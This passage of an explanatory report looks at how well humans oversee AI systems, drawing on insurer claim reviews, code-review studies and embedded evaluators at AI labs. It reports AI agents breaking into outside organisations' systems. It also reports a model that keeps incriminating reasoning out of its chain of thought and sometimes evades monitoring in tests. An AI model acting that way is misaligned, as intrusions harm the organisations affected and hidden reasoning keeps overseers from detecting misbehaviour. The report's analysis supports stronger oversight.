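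A law requiring immediate notification could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. If a regulator had asked OpenAI in July for a list of every such incident, OpenAI would have omitted this one even if it had answered honestly. The agent's activity had left records from the first day, but OpenAI could not disclose the breach until someone examined those records and recognised it.

The agency had not noticed the breach either. Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. On 18 September, a briefing for the minister described the incident as low impact and reported no evidence of access to patient records, in wording close to that of OpenAI's email. That day, the agency's security team was still checking its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI reported. The briefing may therefore have rested largely on the company's account,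 though a reader might have taken it for independent confirmation.

Searching for incidents of this kind is expensive. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with AI models, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. A smaller developer might be unable to afford such a search, and would then have fewer incidents to report. A long list of incidents can therefore reflect a thorough search, much as a hospital's count of reported failures can rise while its service improves.

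### The promise of embedded evaluators

Outside researchers have tested AI models for years, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that these researchers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. In September 2026, while OpenAI was dealing with the consequences of its agents' break-ins, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon followed, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

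The arrangements at Anthropic came first. On 15 October, the company announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

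Anthropic is more restrictive with its other evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The term "embedded evaluator" can therefore mean someone who works inside the company with broad access or, used loosely, someone who reviews a single chapter.

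OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro, the company offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

Under these terms, the assessors can see less than an employee could. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such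 as deception, while Apollo's work is to last four months.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the published terms, because employees do not ordinarily need prior approval for each colleague they speak to.

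### What an evaluator on site could see

Suppose an AI company reports that staff review every alert from its monitoring system. A reader can't check this from the report, but an evaluator with access to the system could use the same tests as the auditor of the invented office: a workload calculation, repeated decisions and, with the company's agreement, a planted action that should raise an alarm. She could also sample the raw alerts, which would include any that nobody reviewed.

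Apollo's assignment at OpenAI could allow some of this. ITPro reports that Apollo will have access to behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged and to records of interventions, so its researchers could compare the two. The flagged cases would not include behaviour that the systems missed, so Apollo also has to examine whether the safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers' intentions.

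Internal messages would add accounts written for colleagues rather than inspectors. A reviewer might record an alert as "examined, no action" and write to a colleague that she had cleared two hundred alerts before lunch. The message is still work-as-disclosed, and she may be exaggerating. Conversations with staff can also reveal work that an evaluator would not have thought to ask about. The approved list matters because a company that selects the interviewees can leave out the person who knows about a workaround, even unintentionally.

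Employees also have to feel able to talk to assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, citing breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation. Whichever account is right, an employee who has heard Balesni's may be more careful about what she tells an assessor.

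METR's work at Anthropic shows how internal data can add to a company's report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study between August and October in which a small METR team reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had arranged this study before it promised to embed evaluators. METR also used the access to check a section of Anthropic's published risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for that disagreement if it had seen only the published report.

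The public still has to rely on METR's account of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Lorica notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot fully check which end of that range the hidden evidence supports. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends them, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate. Both concerns are plausible, but they would apply to much of the best evidence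 any embedded evaluator finds.

Even with complete access, researchers would have more records than they could read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. The investigation of the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the technology firm Hugging Face, supports his concern. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose output often lacked key details or was wrong. Researchers who depend on such summaries are again working from an account of what happened, and they would have to read a sample of the original records to judge how far to trust it.

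## What reviewers of AI systems have been found to do

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, sent its reviewing doctors a monthly scorecard of how many claims each had cleared. Patients saw only the denial letters these doctors signed. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published figures from Cigna's internal records, so outsiders could compare the review the letters implied with the time doctors spent on it.

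### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

Many American states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect these doctors to examine patient records, consult coverage policies and use their expertise. Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to process 50 claims at a time.

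PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a rule-based matching tool, much simpler than current AI systems. Cigna staff listed the tests and treatments that the company accepted for particular illnesses, and the software compared each claim with the list. It approved matching claims automatically and sent the others to a doctor, who could sign the denials in batches. Cigna (2025) denies in a court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm". The case is still useful for studying oversight of AI, because a person had to approve what a computer recommended. The figures cover 2022 and are not evidence of how Cigna reviews claims today.

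At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take the doctors 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes the average, and ProPublica does not explain how the average in the company's documents was calculated. As a separate check, the scorecards show that one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. If she had worked eight hours on each of those days and done nothing else, she would have had just under ten seconds per claim, about eight times the disputed average but still far too little time to read a patient's file.

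Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It replied more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides in a later lawsuit filed with the court. Cigna says there that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed. It says they could work efficiently because the coverage policies already accounted for the medical evidence. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other.

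Part of this dispute is about what a review consists of. Someone without a medical degree can check in a few seconds whether a diagnosis code is on a list. Deciding whether a patient needed a particular test usually requires the patient's record. Cigna does not mention patient records in its description, and former employees say the doctors never saw them. A doctor's signature on a letter suggests the second kind of review, even if the doctor did only the first.

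ProPublica followed one denial through to an independent review. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. The case does not show how many of the other 300,000 denials were also wrong. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

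### A judge on pushing the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna answered that it had kept this promise because its medical directors were the ones using PxDx.

The judge rejected that argument in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), letting an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the policies. A California statute also allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee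 the algorithm.

At this stage of a case, the judge must treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The order therefore decides what such conduct would mean in law, but not whether it happened. The judge also dismissed much of the case. All six plaintiffs lost their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not pointed to specific policy terms that entitled them to payment.

Three of the six also lost their other claims, because the judge found that Cigna had not used PxDx on their insurance claims. The judge relied on a statement from a Cigna medical officer that the company sends a particular letter after every PxDx denial and that there were no such letters for these three patients. The patients offered no contrary evidence, and it is hard to see where they could have found any, since a patient cannot watch an insurer process a claim. The court had to decide how Cigna had handled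 their insurance claims from Cigna's own account of its letters.

The case is still some way from trial. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Patients in Connecticut have brought a similar suit, and the two sets of lawyers agreed to coordinate their requests for documents, which may show how Cigna calculated the 1.2 seconds.

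A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns reviewers working with its nH Predict software, which compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, for instance after a fracture. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's estimate (less than five hours on a 20-day estimate), and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, even an employee who read the whole file had little freedom to act on it.

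### What appeals reveal about the first review

Appeals are among the few occasions when somebody reviews a denial a second time. In 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. ProPublica reported that the committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance programme for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure and won about 80% of those appeals. Roughly 16 of every 100 refusals were therefore overturned. These refusals came before treatment, whereas PxDx dealt with bills afterwards, so the figure cannot be applied to PxDx.

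The second reviewers evidently did more than repeat the first decision, but they also worked under better conditions. Somebody had objected, often with a doctor's support, and may have sent further documents. Cigna says its medical directors would reverse a denial when an appeal supplied information showing that the test was necessary. In such a case, the first reviewer may have judged the available information correctly, and the error came from having too little of it.

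Appeal figures become less informative as fewer people appeal. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals, which some commentators have described as a "90% error rate" for the software. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so successful appeals would make up about 0.18% of all denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the remaining 99.8% could be much lower than 90%, but nobody has measured it.

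### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies' records of their reviews are much better than those insurers publish. A programmer who wants to change a program usually submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before somebody *merges* it into the product. If the change later proves to be a mistake, somebody can *revert* it. The system records who approved each request, when, and with what comments.

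In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) obtained these records from a mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had met that target on its chosen measure, with the average active developer submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

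Total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a *substantive* review, which He and colleagues define as one containing a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

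The percentages don't show how much the volume had grown, so the table applies them to an imaginary team that used to receive 100 pull requests a month and now receives 310. The table's figures are approximate because they assume that the starting shares still held in early 2025.

| Review by a person | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or other review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
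| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The team's reviewers now comment on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but nine times as many pull requests go through without any human review. A manager could truthfully report the first change as an improvement without mentioning the second.

### What merge and revert rates leave out

The share of pull requests the company merged fell slightly, from 91% before the change to 85% after it. The share that were reverts also fell slightly. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

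A stable merge rate, like the complete records in the invented office, is a very poor measure of how carefully people review. He and colleagues observe that it is even less informative once review has become lenient or automated.

Revert rates are somewhat better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge. If careless reviews had let many serious faults through, developers should have reverted more changes. But developers have to notice a fault before they can revert the change, and a security weakness may go unnoticed for years. They can also fix the fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers checked for this and found that authors were not disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They call this result only suggestive because they could not see whether a fix concerned the same files.

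Comment counts also have weaknesses. A reviewer who reads a clean change for twenty minutes and finds nothing to criticise leaves the same silent approval as one who approves it immediately. Another may write "nice work" under code they have not read. Still, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that none of the extra changes needed a comment, especially as the typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

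The paper does not name the company, which only supplied the data, so there is no public reply from it. Not all the missing reviews were lapses, because late in the period the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and the prescribed process for these did not include a human reviewer. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how much and how deeply people review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more.

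### Whether reviewers wave AI-written code through

These shares fell because reviewers at the company could not keep up with so many changes. The reviewers do not seem to have relaxed when they knew an AI tool had written the code. He and colleagues compared pull requests from the same author in the same month, allowing for their size. After June 2025, those that the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. Reviewers therefore seem to have given AI-written changes slightly more attention than comparable ones, although the label may also have marked more complicated work.

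*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) supports a similar conclusion for publicly visible code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with such signs, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific people accounted for it.

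Review rates were lowest for "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automated work. Reviewers examined fewer than 30% of their pull requests. In early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, the rate for this group was already only about 50%, so at least part of the difference between this group and others comes from who these contributors are or which projects they work on. The later fall of about 20 percentage points is consistent with more automation leading to less human review, but does not prove it.

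*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests people wrote together with AI ended without any explicit review. Developers who did not own the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of these pull requests, and projects approved these outsiders' contributions faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. The researchers observed the opposite pattern with code written by people alone. A volunteer maintainer may read a change without leaving any trace, so the lack of an explicit review doesn't prove that nobody looked. But it would be odd if maintainers consistently wrote the least about outsiders' changes while reading them the most carefully.

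All three studies measure whether people reviewed the code and what traces they left, but not how many errors they caught. Measuring that would require known errors, like those planted in the invented office.

### Green's argument about human ability

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, questioned human oversight before any of these studies appeared. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 40 policies (41 in the published version) that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do this, and that the evidence suggested they cannot.

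On a strong reading, this means that people would fail to oversee algorithms reliably even with enough time, information and authority. On a weaker reading, they fail under the conditions in which organisations usually make them work. Green later drew attention to such conditions, saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

The newer results fit the weaker reading well. Judging by the scorecards, the Cigna doctors could not have read 121,000 files in two months, however able they were. The software reviewers faced twice the load but commented on about the same number of pull requests. At UnitedHealth, if the documents are as described, a target discouraged staff from departing from the software's estimate.

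None of this tests the strong reading, because we can't tell what a doctor would have noticed in a file she never opened. The independent reviewer who read van Terheyden's record did find the mistake, and so, presumably, did many of those who decided the Medicare Advantage appeals. These examples count against any claim that people can never correct such systems. But they are not a fair sample, because in each one a patient had already pointed to the decision that might be wrong, while a caseworker reviewing 200 recommendations has no such hint.

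Even the weaker reading is a serious objection to policies that only require a human reviewer. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours in two months, the full working time of about 76 doctors. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests on the PxDx list typically cost. For years Cigna had paid such claims without reviewing them because review was not worth the money. The tool saved money largely because doctors did not review the claims individually. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and was "not efficient".

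A rule that requires human review therefore relies on the organisation as well as the reviewer. The organisation must be willing to pay for the reviewer's time, even when doing so cancels much of what it hoped to gain from the software. It can formally meet the requirement for far less money. The California judge's reading of the insurance policies would make this riskier, but only where somebody can find out how long the reviews took.

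### When the reviewer reads the AI system's own account

By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. A person reviewing one of them can read the code, but may start with a title and description that an AI tool also wrote. Such titles and descriptions are work-as-disclosed, like the machine logs that Patriarca and colleagues discuss.

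He and colleagues had to rely on such accounts themselves to work out whether the additional pull requests contained new features, bug fixes or routine maintenance. The titles were among the few clues they had. They could classify 78% of pull requests with the AI label, compared with 63% of the others, because AI tools write titles in a more regular form. This made the AI-written work easier to sort, and neat descriptions also make a reviewer's job easier, whether or not they are correct. The researchers had no independent record of what each change accomplished, and they warn that AI tools may describe the same work differently from people.

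Suppose the system in the invented office now adds a paragraph to each recommendation, such as "Income checked against three payslips and found to exceed the limit". As in the earlier example, 2% of its recommendations are wrong. Suppose also that the paragraph sounds convincing for 95% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. A caseworker who reads a convincing paragraph should lower her estimate of the chance of error only from 2% to about 1.9%, but she would probably feel much more confident than that. To learn more, she has to open the payslips, which takes the time that the paragraph was supposed to save.

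Automated review adds another account of the work. A developer who approves a change because an AI reviewer raised no objection is relying on one system's statement about another system's work. This may be reasonable if someone has measured how often the AI reviewer misses faults. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

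Many current AI models also produce a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a task before and while they act. According to Fortune (2026), companies monitor this text as one way to check that AI agents are not taking unintended or unauthorised actions. It can reveal more than a final summary, just as a reviewer can be franker in a message to a colleague than in her official report. But it is also an account, and may leave out some of what influenced the action.

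When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that this check had become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's "monitorability" was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The overview gives no figure for the size of the decrease.

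OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which its researchers told the model to avoid detection, so they show what it can do under pressure more than what it ordinarily does. The company found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. It reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

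That last result is harder to interpret because monitorability also declined. If each model had misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor had caught 80 of Sol's actions but only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would have halved even though the models behaved equally badly. OpenAI's other evaluations make a real improvement more likely than this example suggests, and a monitor that also sees the model's actions does not rely on the model's reasoning alone. But nobody can tell from the number of flags whether behavior improved without also knowing how much misbehavior the monitor misses.

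Commentators disagree about the cause and how worried to be. OpenAI told Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that the company did not intend this. Sydney Von Arx, who later criticised the limits on OpenAI's embedded assessors, called the loss of insight "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". Fortune describes reports of a new design in which the model does part of its reasoning without words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that first reported this of causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited how far the design went.

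The explanations matter to anyone who reviews an agent's work because they call for different remedies. If a model writes too little, its developer could try to make it write more. If it leaves out incriminating details, a longer text may still omit them. And if some of the processing never becomes text, even a detailed and accurate account would omit part of the work. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. In the meantime, a reviewer can compare the agent's account with the files it changed and the commands it ran, if her employer gives her enough time.
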